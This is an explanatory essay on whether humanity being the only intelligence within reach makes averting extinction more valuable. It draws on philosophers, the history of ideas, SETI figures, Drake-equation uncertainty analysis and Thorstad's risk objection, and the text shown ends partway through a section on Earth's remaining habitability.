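# Human Uniqueness and the Value of Averting Extinction

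## The argument and where it comes from

Human extinction is the end of humanity with no descendants, biological or otherwise, to carry on its projects. Most people agree that it would be terrible, but they disagree about how much worse it would be than a disaster that killed nearly everyone but left survivors to rebuild. Part of that disagreement is about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere. "Intelligence" here means the capacity to build a technological civilization and to act for moral reasons. As far as anyone knows, it has arisen only once. If it would never arise again, human extinction would also end science, deliberate moral effort and everything else that only intelligent beings do. Several philosophers, including Derek Parfit, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, have concluded that preventing extinction matters more for that reason.

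The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence has arisen only once.
2. If humanity dies out, no other intelligence will arise or arrive within the region that humanity could have used.
3. Most of the value that the future could hold depends on intelligence, either to create it or to protect it.
4. So human extinction would forfeit nearly all of the value that the future could hold.

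The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 matters only as evidence for premise 2. Someone could reject premise 1 because they believe, say, that a civilization rose and fell in a distant galaxy a billion years ago, and still accept everything else. The argument also depends on the assumption that a future with humanity would be good on balance. A pessimist who expects the next million years to be mostly misery can accept all three premises and still not regret losing that future.

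An obvious objection to premise 3 is that other animals feel pleasure and pain, so a planet without people would still have plenty of both. The usual reply is that other animals cannot leave the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, and that only humans can set out to cure a disease or reduce the suffering of another species. The strength of this reply depends partly on how one adds up welfare. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, so a long future containing trillions of good lives is worth vastly more than a short one. Someone who thinks that only people alive today count will see much less at stake, because people who are never born cannot be worse off for it.

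### Three senses of "alone"

Humanity could be alone on Earth, in the reachable universe, or in the universe as a whole. The reachable universe is the region a civilization starting from Earth now could ever travel to. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship could follow.

The argument requires that humanity is alone in the reachable universe, and that this region would stay empty after we were gone. Few dispute that we are alone on Earth, since no other species here has built a technological civilization and nobody has found the remains of an earlier one. This tells us little about the rest of the Galaxy, which could contain many other civilizations. The argument does not require that we are alone in the whole universe, a far stronger claim that is very probably false if the universe is infinite. A civilization that could never reach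 our part of space could not take up what we had left behind, so its existence would not affect premise 2.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Something that has happened only once so far may still happen again. The first animals with eyes were for a time the only ones, but eyes later evolved in many separate lineages. Humanity may likewise just be early. On Earth, a species that already occupies the whole planet may also keep any rival from developing, in which case the lack of a second civilization while we are here is poor evidence about what would happen after we were gone. To conclude that civilization would never arise again, one needs some reason to think that its first appearance was improbable and not just recent.

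### What extinction would cost

The stake in human extinction is the value of the future if humanity survives, minus the expected value of the future if it does not. Let H be the value of the future if humanity survives. Let p be the chance of replacement, meaning that another intelligence makes use of the time and resources that humanity would have used, and let R be the value that the replacement would create. If a future with no intelligence in it counts as zero, then

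stake = H − pR

The zero is a simplification because it leaves out the welfare of wild animals. The units are arbitrary. Setting H at 100 in the first four cases makes it easy to see how much depends on the other two numbers.

| Case | H | p | R | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces humanity | 100 | 0 | – | 100 |
| A replacement is likely and just as good | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| A replacement is likely and does harm | 100 | 0.9 | −50 | 145 |
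| A replacement is likely and does better | 100 | 0.9 | 150 | −35 |
| Neighbours take 60% of the space whatever happens to us | 40 | 0.9 | 40 | 4 |

These differences also affect how much it matters to reduce the risk of extinction. Lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of what is at stake, which is 1 unit if nobody would replace us and a tenth of a unit if an equally good successor probably would.

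People tend to overlook the case where the replacement is harmful. A possible successor makes extinction less bad only if it would do some good. If it would fill the reachable universe with suffering, humanity's survival is worth more than it would be in an empty universe, because survival also keeps the successor out. At the other extreme, a replacement worth more than H divided by p (about 111 here) makes the stake negative. The calculation then favours extinction, as far as the long future is concerned, and many people would take that as a sign that the calculation is missing something.

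Whether humanity is unique can affect H as well as p. In the last row of the table, humanity has neighbours who will settle most of the space it could have settled, so its future is smaller even if it survives. If it dies out, they will probably settle its share too. Together, these changes reduce the stake to 4, from 100 in the case where nobody replaces humanity.

Civilizations that our fate does not affect do not change the value of averting human extinction. If they contribute some amount B to the value of the universe, then on the total view B counts whether or not humanity survives, and the difference (B + H) − (B + pR) is still H − pR. Other inhabited worlds make the loss of this one less bad only if their civilizations would take over something that humanity would have used.

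Extinction also differs from existential catastrophe, which is an event that permanently destroys most of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, whether or not it kills everyone. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Conversely, if humanity died out but another species evolved on Earth and did everything humanity might have done, the extinction would be a disaster for the people who died but not an existential catastrophe. In the formula, p and R would both be high in that case.

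### From plenitude to loneliness

The idea that the fate of intelligence might depend on one species is fairly new. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) argues that for most of history people could not take extinction seriously, because they believed that nothing valuable could vanish from the universe for good. He distinguishes extinction from the much older idea of apocalypse, in which the end of the world completes a moral order and its meaning survives in souls, gods or a reborn creation. After extinction in the modern sense, the physical universe continues with nobody in it who could find meaning in anything.

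Moynihan traces the older confidence to the principle of plenitude, which he explains in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. In its simplest form, the principle says that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger form adds that it will happen again and again. The principle rests on an unfamiliar definition of "possible" as "happens at some time". Humans exist now, so humans are possible, so there will be humans again after any gap, however long. Aristotle reasoned in a similar way about the past. He argued that if species could disappear for good, they would already have done so over an unlimited stretch of time, and since the world is full of species, they must be imperishable. The Roman poet Lucretius also denied that any kind of thing is unique and held that other worlds have their own peoples, though he often looks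 like an exception because he wrote that our world would age and fall apart.

This does not require belief in God or in a benevolent cosmos. Moynihan points out that ancient authors who were indifferent to humanity's importance still assumed that humanity would return. Christian writers added the claim that creation is as full of good things as it can be. Around 1800, the English theologian William Paley argued that even mice and mosquitoes served a purpose, because lesser creatures filled the places where no humans lived and so kept the value in the world from falling below a certain level. Anyone who accepts Paley's account has to reject premise 3.

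This confidence survived the new astronomy of the seventeenth century. If the Earth was one planet among many, people inferred, the others had inhabitants too. Moynihan calls the attitude of the next two centuries "cosmic nonchalance" and collects examples in the Popular Science essay *Aliens used to keep our fear of extinction at bay*. In the 1680s the English astronomer Edmond Halley was one of the few people to suggest that cataclysms had wiped out whole populations of species before our time. He added that human civilization had recovered after each one and would again, and held that only this recovery could morally justify such an event. In 1750 another English astronomer, Thomas Wright, compared the destruction of a planet like ours to everyday births and deaths on Earth. At a dinner party in the 1760s, somebody asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would die out. Diderot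 said yes, but that the two-legged animal called man would evolve again after some millions of years.

Two different beliefs are involved here, and they support different conclusions. Halley and Diderot expected what was lost to return on Earth. In the terms used above, they put p close to 1 and R close to H, which leaves a stake near zero, so their calm was reasonable given what they believed. Wright's comparison depends on the number of inhabited worlds, which is irrelevant on the total view. A thousand happy planets do not make the loss of one any smaller, just as a city's other residents do not make a murder there less bad. Nonchalance about a lost planet makes sense only if a new one replaces it, and Moynihan reports that people of the time also generally believed that another populated planet would grow for every one destroyed.

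Doubts about both beliefs appeared at about the same time. Also in 1750, the French polymath Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a history of the Earth that described cycles of ruin and renewal but left open whether people would come back. When a reviewer demanded an answer, Le Cat joked that our fossils would interest the inhabitants of the new world, "if there be any". In the 1770s, the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach ridiculed the guess that beings like us live on other planets, and wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would be lost forever. By 1830, the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling thought it naive to assume that humanlike beings exist everywhere.

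Much of the pressure came from geology rather than astronomy. Geologists found that the Earth had a long history before humans, which undid the assumption that everything possible had already happened here. By 1800 the anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. *Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) gives equal credit to demography, which taught people to see humanity as one biological population that could die out, and to probability theory, which let them reason about disasters that nobody had yet seen. *Thomas Moynihan*, Maheshwari's review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, adds Dollo's law, a principle of evolutionary biology which holds that organisms never return to an earlier state, even under the conditions in which they once thrived. The law is evidence against Diderot's idea that humans would return, but not against the emergence of a different species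 that builds cities, which would be enough for the purposes of the stake.

The evidence for Moynihan's thesis consists mostly of quotations from educated Europeans, many of them striking. They show that belief in a full universe and a lack of worry about extinction went together for a long time, but not that one caused the other. Moynihan admits that the record is incomplete and compares it to the fossil record, where the oldest known specimen is almost never the first of its kind. When asked, in effect, what would refute him, he said it would be a writer from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord, and he conceded that this is a very loose test.

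The change was also slower and less even than a sequence of named periods suggests. In 1796, a generation after d'Holbach, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace observed that the small chance of a comet collision adds up over long ages, but he was still confident that civilization would re-emerge afterwards. Moynihan finds that belief in the re-evolution of humanlike beings was still widespread in 1918. By his account, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked only around 1930 that if civilization collapsed and people survived, an advanced civilization was not guaranteed to develop again.

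The belief that humanity is alone in the universe also did not make extinction seem urgent by itself. By Moynihan's own account, many people between 1800 and 1950 accepted that humanity could die out for good, but few thought it a pressing danger. Nuclear weapons changed that. The attention a disaster deserves depends on its probability as well as on what is at stake, and the bomb raised the probability, whatever anyone believed about other planets. Moynihan thinks the bomb also affected beliefs about what was at stake, because after Hiroshima people began to suspect that technological intelligence was rare, or even that it tends to destroy its owners. In the 1960s the first radio searches for other civilizations found nothing, and biologists began to insist that evolution elsewhere need not produce anything like a human.

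In the interview, Moynihan says that extinction would defeat the whole effort to make the world better, provided that there are no other intelligent agents in our cosmic vicinity. This is "alone" in the reachable sense, or something close to it. He also says that his book gave humanity too much unique significance. Arthur C. Clarke (1992) was less hesitant. In *Why is it so important to look for intelligent life*, he took the view that, if we are alone, we are the guardians of the Galaxy.

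### Shklovskii and Sagan

Iosif Shklovskii (1916–1985), a Soviet astrophysicist, changed sides on this question during his career. His book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* came out in 1962. According to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019), it became the founding text of the Soviet search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The American astronomer Carl Sagan wanted it in English, but Soviet rules made a plain translation difficult, so the two men published an expanded version as co-authors in 1966. In a passage reproduced on the book site Babelio, Sagan described them both as cautious optimists and estimated that the Galaxy has perhaps 50,000 to one million civilizations well ahead of ours. Technical civilizations would then be a few hundred to about 1,000 light years apart.

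At a workshop in 1975 Shklovskii argued instead that our civilization is unique, and he published the case the next year. Yulii Mentsin retells the episode in Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *«Отступничество» астрофизика Иосифа Шкловского* ("The 'Apostasy' of the Astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii", 2021). Shklovskii now thought that places suitable for life were rarer by orders of magnitude than astronomers had supposed. He noted that radio telescopes could already pick up artificial signals from several hundred light years away, but nobody had detected any. There was also no trace of a "cosmic miracle", the Soviet astronomers' term for engineering on an astronomical scale. Shklovskii concluded that we are alone, if not in the whole universe then at least in our Galaxy or even in the local system of galaxies, and that the evidence for this was considerably better than the evidence for many inhabited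 worlds.

The radio silence was weaker evidence than he claimed. By the 1966 estimate, the nearest civilization might well be 1,000 light years away, beyond the range he quoted, and few people had listened carefully. One Soviet group spent 1968 and 1969 listening to eleven nearby stars and the Andromeda galaxy. The absence of miracles is stronger evidence, because a civilization that had rebuilt a large part of its galaxy ought to be visible from very far away.

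Colleagues such as Nikolai Kardashev and Vsevolod Troitsky criticised the idea, and Shklovskii debated it with the novelist Stanisław Lem. Others accused him of obscurantism and of betraying the cause for which Giordano Bruno had died. A more serious objection is that the universe looks much the same in every direction and obeys the same laws throughout, so a single civilization near an ordinary star would be very odd. The astrophysicist V. M. Lipunov makes this objection in an essay collected in Russky Pereplet's *SUPER RATIO*, though he grants that the chance that we are unique is not so small.

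In later editions of *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, Shklovskii wrote that humanity's solitude immeasurably raises the value of its achievements, increases its responsibility, and makes war and the ruin of the environment plainly unacceptable. This is close to the argument set out at the start, but it leaves out the premises.

In a 1985 paper, Shklovskii gave up the belief in human uniqueness that the argument rested on. He hypothesized instead that intelligence is a dead end, an overgrown trait like the bulk of the dinosaurs, so that technological civilizations appear and soon destroy themselves. He called the Earth a cemetery of species, with about two million alive out of perhaps a billion that have existed. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, notes that Shklovskii had already warned in 1965 that a developing civilization faces profound crises,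 one of which may prove fatal, and had given the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example.

Both hypotheses explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, but they have opposite effects on the stake. If civilizations almost never arise, p is low and H may still be large. If they arise often and soon die, our own prospects are probably poor too, which makes H small. The lack of signs therefore supports the argument from uniqueness only to the extent that rarity explains it better than early death does.

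Sagan's views are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that people had to feel alone before extinction could trouble them. He had expected a well-populated Galaxy, though *Time* quotes him as unable to say that there is life elsewhere, only that there are reasons to think it possible. He became one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons. In 1983, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that humanity ran a high risk of extinction unless the United States and the Soviet Union halted their arms race. He measured the loss by counting the people who would never be born, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about a hundred years and ten million years as the typical span of a successful species. Roughly five billion people in each of 100,000 centuries comes to 500 trillion. By that measure, Sagan wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed "only"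 hundreds of millions.

This sum is the same whether or not the rest of the Galaxy is empty. A civilization several hundred light years away would not produce the people whom a war on Earth kept from being born, and unless it came here it would not use the Earth's next ten million years either. Sagan could expect a million such civilizations and still put p near zero for everything he was counting. Moynihan's history is consistent with Sagan's example if one narrows it a little. Before extinction could look like a great loss, people had to stop believing that something would replace what was lost, though they could still believe in inhabited worlds.

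## If no other intelligence exists within reach

Sagan counted only people who would have lived on Earth. Writers who think it matters whether anyone lives elsewhere usually imagine a larger future, in which humanity's descendants settle other stars. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit described such a future near the end of his last book, *On What Matters* (2017). He wrote that what matters most now is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival. If humanity survives the next few centuries, its descendants or successors could end those risks by spreading through the Galaxy. He added that if we are the only rational beings in the universe, "it matters even more whether we shall have descendants or successors". He mentioned that some recent evidence suggests we are alone, but did not explain why that should matter.

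Toby Ord gives five reasons for protecting humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020). EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists them as the present, the future, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance. Only cosmic significance explicitly depends on our being alone. Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, in which case only humans can understand the universe, protect other living things from harm or help life to flourish on other planets. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), likewise holds that the rarity of intelligent life gives humans a responsibility. Some of Ord's other reasons would apply even if intelligent life were common in the galaxy. Extinction would still kill people alive today, and a generation that let it happen would still have failed the generations before it.

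The astronomer Martin Rees has argued several times, most clearly in Prospect's *The science of eternity* (2002), that if Earth is the only home of intelligence, its fate might decide between a near eternity of ever more complex life and one with nothing in it but "base matter". If the cosmos already teems with life, he wrote, nothing that happens on Earth would make much difference to life's long-range future. By the estimates he cites, Earth's biosphere cannot last much beyond a billion years, so nearly all of that eternity of complex life depends on life leaving the planet. In *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it?*, Rees (2005) said that a failed search for alien signals would boost "our cosmic self-esteem". In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) gives the reason: post-human life from Earth has ample time to spread through the Galaxy.

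Rees's contrast holds only if, in a universe with many intelligent species, others would fill the space that humanity left empty, and if our descendants can travel between the stars.

### Two meanings of "even more"

Parfit's "even more" could mean that nothing would make up for the loss of humanity, or that humanity is worth more because there is only one of it. On the first reading, humanity is like the only well in a village. The village loses more when the well runs dry than a village with ten wells would, even though its water is no better. On the second reading, humanity is like a painter's only surviving picture, which may be worth more than it would be if fifty others had survived.

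The total view supports the comparison with the well, because if nothing would replace humanity, p is zero and all of H is at stake. It doesn't support the comparison with the picture, because a greater distance to the nearest inhabited planet doesn't make anyone's life better.

Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts both comparisons and adds a third idea. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), he separates the value of a thing from its significance, or how much attention it deserves given everything else there is. A pain is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, but its significance can shrink as we take more into account, just as a tragedy that fills a local newspaper gets no mention in a history of the country. The size of the universe therefore does not make humanity insignificant, since nearly all of it contains nothing to care about. But if the universe has very many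 other inhabitants, Kahane writes, our significance would be "massively diluted" and it would make little difference whether we continued to exist.

The last step does not follow on the total view, because the value lost in human extinction does not depend on civilizations that our fate does not affect. Humanity might account for 1% of the value in a crowded universe and all of it in an empty one, but its extinction would remove the same amount from both. We should therefore spend the same amount on deflecting an asteroid in either case, even though someone with limited sympathy might reasonably give humanity a smaller share of it in the crowded universe.

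Kahane's other two points match the well and the picture. He says that if life is rare, we are "not *at all* easily replaceable", which is a claim about p. He also says that rarity raises our value, as it does for the remains of an ancient statue when few others like it exist. Anyone convinced by this second point has to add it to the total view as a separate kind of value.

### How much more space

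Being alone also makes H larger, because nobody else will have claimed the places that humanity could settle. How much larger depends on how far humanity could go. Ord explains in *The Precipice Quotes*, a collection of passages from his book, that a ray of light sent out today could reach any galaxy now less than 16 billion light years away, which is the edge of the reachable universe. The observable universe extends 46 billion light years in every direction, so the reachable part is about 4% of its volume, but that still includes a vast number of galaxies.

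Even the Galaxy alone would be a large inheritance. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, points out that travellers who could cover seven light years at a time could reach almost every star in it by moving on from each new place, and that some of those stars will still be burning trillions of years from now. The EA Forum article cites estimates that the universe's resources could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or 10⁵⁸ minds running on computers, though what happens may fall far short of what the resources would allow. These estimates show why neighbours matter much more to the future Ord describes than to the one Sagan described, because a civilization in another galaxy may take a large part of the resources needed for those 10³⁵ lives.

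The effects on p and on H multiply. In the earlier example, neighbours settled 60% of the available space and would probably have settled humanity's share if humanity died out, which left a stake of 4. If the neighbours would never settle humanity's share, the stake would be 40. With no neighbours, it would be 100. Being alone therefore makes extinction 25 times worse in this example, by a factor of 10 because nobody would take humanity's place and a factor of 2.5 because humanity would have more space to settle.

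### What one origin can tell us

The appearance of intelligence on Earth does not show that it is common, though people often infer this because the Galaxy has hundreds of billions of other stars. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had failed to arise. Imagine one universe in which intelligence appears on every tenth planet and another in which it appears on one planet in 10²⁰. In both, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did appear, so its appearance on ours does not help us tell which universe we are in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe from places where observers evolved.

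The same effect weakens a more careful argument for optimism, that life must start easily because it appeared early in the Earth's history. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve from the first cells, it will appear only on planets where life happened to start early. Observers would then find that life began early on their own planet even if early starts were extremely rare. A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence that life starts easily, because our existence did not depend on it.

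Some philosophers disagree that our own case is uninformative. They hold that you should treat your existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which favours a crowded universe. But even they need a prior estimate of how likely life is to begin, and estimates differ most on that question.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The usual way to estimate the number of civilizations is the Drake equation:

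N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The next three terms are the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent species that make themselves detectable. L is how many years a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use the equation multiply their best guesses for the terms.

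The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the Galaxy is full of civilizations and the fact that we see none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. In the example, the chance of intelligence arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. On these estimates, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 in 10⁴⁴.

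If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the factors, and repeat this many times, the average number of civilizations is still 100, but 21% of the galaxies are empty. Some draws include several small factors, whose product can easily fall below one in 100 billion. Other draws give many hundreds of civilizations and pull the average up. The average is therefore a poor guide to how surprised we should be by an empty galaxy.

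Sandberg and colleagues apply this to the real equation in two ways. First, they collect the values that other researchers have proposed for each term, pick one per term at random, and multiply them together. The published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two thirds are above 100. But the randomly combined estimates have a long tail of very low values, which gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

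For the second method they set their own ranges. Astronomers know the rate of star formation fairly well, but nobody knows how easily life begins. The fraction of planets on which it does is

f<sub>l</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λVt</sup>

where V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time. The time is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. The volume could be off by a factor of 10²⁰ or more, because life may need a thin film of exactly the right chemicals near a source of heat. The rate is worse still. If the first living system needed many parts to come together by chance, each extra part makes the wait many times longer, so a modest uncertainty about the number of parts becomes an enormous one about the rate. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the three together are uncertain by at least 200 orders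 of magnitude. They represent this with a bell curve for the logarithm of λVt, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet and with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

The average value of N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32, less than one civilization per galaxy. There is a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before anyone has looked at the sky. The authors then adjust these figures for several observations, taken one at a time:

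| What we have observed | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence hardly changes anything, which is another reason to think that Shklovskii read too much into it. The absence of settlers matters much more, but only if a civilization that lasted long enough would probably have spread this far and left traces we could recognize. The argument from uniqueness is about the reachable universe, which is larger than a single galaxy (the left-hand column) and smaller than the observable universe (the right-hand column). The right-hand column is the better guide because the reachable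 universe is much closer in size to the observable universe.

These percentages look more precise than they are. Half of the bell curve lies below one origin of life per planet, and the curve is so wide that nearly all of that half corresponds to an empty galaxy. The 52% therefore mostly reflects where the authors centred the curve. They say they centred it high to make their own conclusion harder to reach, and that moving it up by another ten orders of magnitude changes little. Setting every other term to the most optimistic value in the literature still leaves a 41% chance of an empty galaxy. Rejecting the conclusion would require knowing much more about the origin of life than anyone does now.

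Shklovskii's change of mind raised the question of whether the silence means that civilizations are rare or that they are short-lived, and the calculation helps answer it. When Sandberg and colleagues account for the empty sky, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their estimate of how long civilizations last falls by a factor of about two at most. The observation mainly affects the term we knew least about. So an empty sky is weak evidence that humanity will soon destroy itself and much stronger evidence that life rarely begins, which also makes it less likely that anyone would replace us. This conclusion would change if our uncertainty about life's origin were smaller than about seven orders of magnitude, or if we were equally uncertain about how many civilizations become detectable.

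### What astrobiologists think

Most scientists who study the question think that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere. *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, *Nature Astronomy*, 2025) presents the results of four surveys. In *Do aliens exist?*, an article for general readers, Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, writes that 86.6% of astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe, 67.4% agreed about complex life and 58.2% about intelligent life. Only 10.2% disagreed about intelligent life, which leaves nearly a third neutral.

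This is weaker evidence against the argument from uniqueness than it appears, because the statement covered the whole universe, not just the reachable part. Someone who expects the nearest civilization to be a trillion light years away should still agree with the statement.

Vickers also argues for the majority view. If there are 10²⁰ habitable worlds and life begins on only one in 10¹⁸ of them, there would still be 100 living worlds, so he thinks that only "the most radical pessimists" should disagree with the survey's statement about basic life. But the curve that Sandberg and colleagues use gives about a 36% chance that the rate is below one in 10¹⁸. Their curve is about life that can evolve into something complex, so the two positions do not directly contradict each other. Still, a rate that sounds absurdly pessimistic to Vickers is well within the range they think we should take seriously.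 He rightly says there is no compelling reason to believe that life needs astronomically rare conditions, but there is also none to believe that it does not.

Nothing found since then has settled the matter. In 2025 astronomers announced promising signs of life in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet outside the Solar System. A follow-up poll of nearly 500 scientists found that fewer than 7% of astrobiologists believed the claim, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026).

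If we discovered that life capable of complex evolution begins on practically every habitable planet, and kept Sandberg and colleagues' ranges for the other factors, the chance that we are alone would fall from 52% to roughly 10% for the Galaxy and to zero for the observable universe. Finding microbes would not by itself establish that such life is this common. These results also depend on the assumption that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life, which many biologists would call generous.

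### Thorstad's objection

So far the argument has treated H as a very large number. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is a mistake if humanity is in as much danger as people who worry about extinction usually say. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and in each century there is the same risk r that humanity dies out. The expected value of the future is then

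v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

Now suppose we lower the risk for this century alone by a fraction f, where f = 0.5 halves it. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, the expected total value of this century and the ones after it is v/r. Multiplying the two gives fv, because r cancels out. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth just one century of human life. This is true however many galaxies lie within reach, because a humanity that faces a 20% risk every century will almost certainly die out before it gets to them.

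Thorstad allows for the objection that later centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will be alive and their lives will be better. At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century of present-day life if value grows in proportion to time, and four and a half centuries if it grows with the square of time. At a risk of 0.2% per century, a one-tenth cut is worth 50 and 49,950 centuries respectively, so greater optimism about survival leads to much larger values.

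Being alone affects the model because a civilization that spread in all directions at a steady speed would fill a volume that grew with the cube of time, as long as it met no others. Extending Thorstad's calculation to cubic growth makes the same cut in a 20% risk worth about 60 centuries, which is far more than before but still far less than 10³⁵ lives.

Reducing extinction risk this century has very large value only if we assume that the risk will later fall sharply. Thorstad, borrowing a phrase from Sagan, calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries while it learns to handle dangerous technology, and much less afterwards. If a 20% risk per century lasted for three centuries and then dropped to 0.01%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 128 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model,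 where the risk stays constant. Both Parfit and Ord rely on something like this hypothesis. Parfit expects our descendants to end the risks by spreading through the Galaxy. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and says that humanity must get the risk down and keep it down because it cannot survive many centuries like this one.

Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence for the hypothesis. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, and if humanity were alone, it would have no hostile neighbours to fear. But it is less clear that distance would protect people from weapons or machines that can travel as easily as people can.

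His objection is serious for anyone who says that preventing extinction is astronomically important just because the future could be so large. It weakens Parfit's "even more" much less, because that claim is a comparison. If high risk shrinks humanity's expected future to a few centuries, losing those centuries is still worse when nobody would replace them.

### If humanity's future would be bad

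The last difficulty is that H could be negative. If humanity is alone, Kahane says, creating hell on Earth would make the universe itself bad. There would be no happier civilizations elsewhere to outweigh it. On the total view, the amount of suffering matters, and being alone increases that too, because a cruel or careless civilization with no neighbours has more room to spread.

This could happen without anyone wanting it. Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets, where most of them would starve or be eaten young, as many do here. People might also create vast numbers of computer programs without realizing that the programs can suffer. Defenders of humanity's future often reply that many people try to make the world better and hardly anyone tries to make it worse. That is a good reason to expect deliberate efforts to do more good than harm, but it is less reassuring about accidents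 and indifference.

For people who are unsure whether survival is good, one advantage of it is that humanity can later discover that it is doing harm and stop. If humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, nobody will be left to decide that this was a mistake. The advantage disappears if a bad system takes hold that its subjects can never remove. If we are alone, nobody will come from outside to help them.

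Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's future would be worth 100 and a 20% chance that it would be worth −100. The expected value is 60, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.6. If humanity survives, raising the chance of the good future by one percentage point is worth 2, about three times as much.

The case with neighbours assumes that they settle 60% of the space, would probably take humanity's share if we went extinct, and have the same odds of a good future as we do. Improving humanity's future by one point is then worth 0.8, because that future is smaller. Lowering the risk of extinction by one point is worth only 0.024, because the neighbours would probably do about as well in our place. Being alone raises the value of both, but it raises the value of preventing extinction far more, from about 1/33 of the value of improving the future to about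 a third.

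## If another intelligent species could evolve on Earth

Diderot guessed that the two-legged animal would evolve again after some millions of years, and a modern version of his argument uses better dates. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about 8 million years ago, and the first mammals lived about 200 million years ago. The Earth should stay habitable for perhaps another 500 million years, at a cautious estimate. If humans died out but chimpanzees survived, there would be enough time for an ape to evolve into a civilized species about sixty times over. If only small, primitive mammals survived, there would still be enough time for this to happen twice. By this reasoning, p is close to 1, and the main long-term harm of human extinction is a delay.

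MacAskill describes this estimate in *What We Owe the Future* and rejects it. He argues that because we see no sign of other civilizations, at least one of the steps that lead to them is probably very unlikely, and that step might have to happen again for a successor to evolve. He adds that even a 90% chance of a successor would leave a 10% chance that nothing ever replaced us, which is enough to make extinction a pressing risk.

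His reply depends partly on why we have seen no sign of alien life. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill mentions a critic, James Fodor, whose revision of Sandberg and colleagues' model gives only a 6% chance that the Galaxy has no other life. If Fodor is right, we probably see no aliens for some other reason, such as the difficulty of travel between stars, and their apparent absence is weaker evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

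A simpler problem with the optimistic estimate is that its dates come from the one lineage that succeeded. If apes took an average of 8 million years to evolve into a species that builds civilizations, the chance of 500 million years passing without a successor would be about 1 in 10²⁷. But the chimpanzee lineage started from the same ancestor and had the same 8 million years, and it did not produce a civilization. Neither did the lineages of about 7,000 other living mammal species, which have had 200 million years. Humans did not exist for almost all of that time, so they cannot have held the other lineages back.

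### How long the Earth has left

The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually make the Earth too hot for large animals. Plants may fail first, because warming speeds up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Most trees and many food crops cannot grow once carbon dioxide falls too low.

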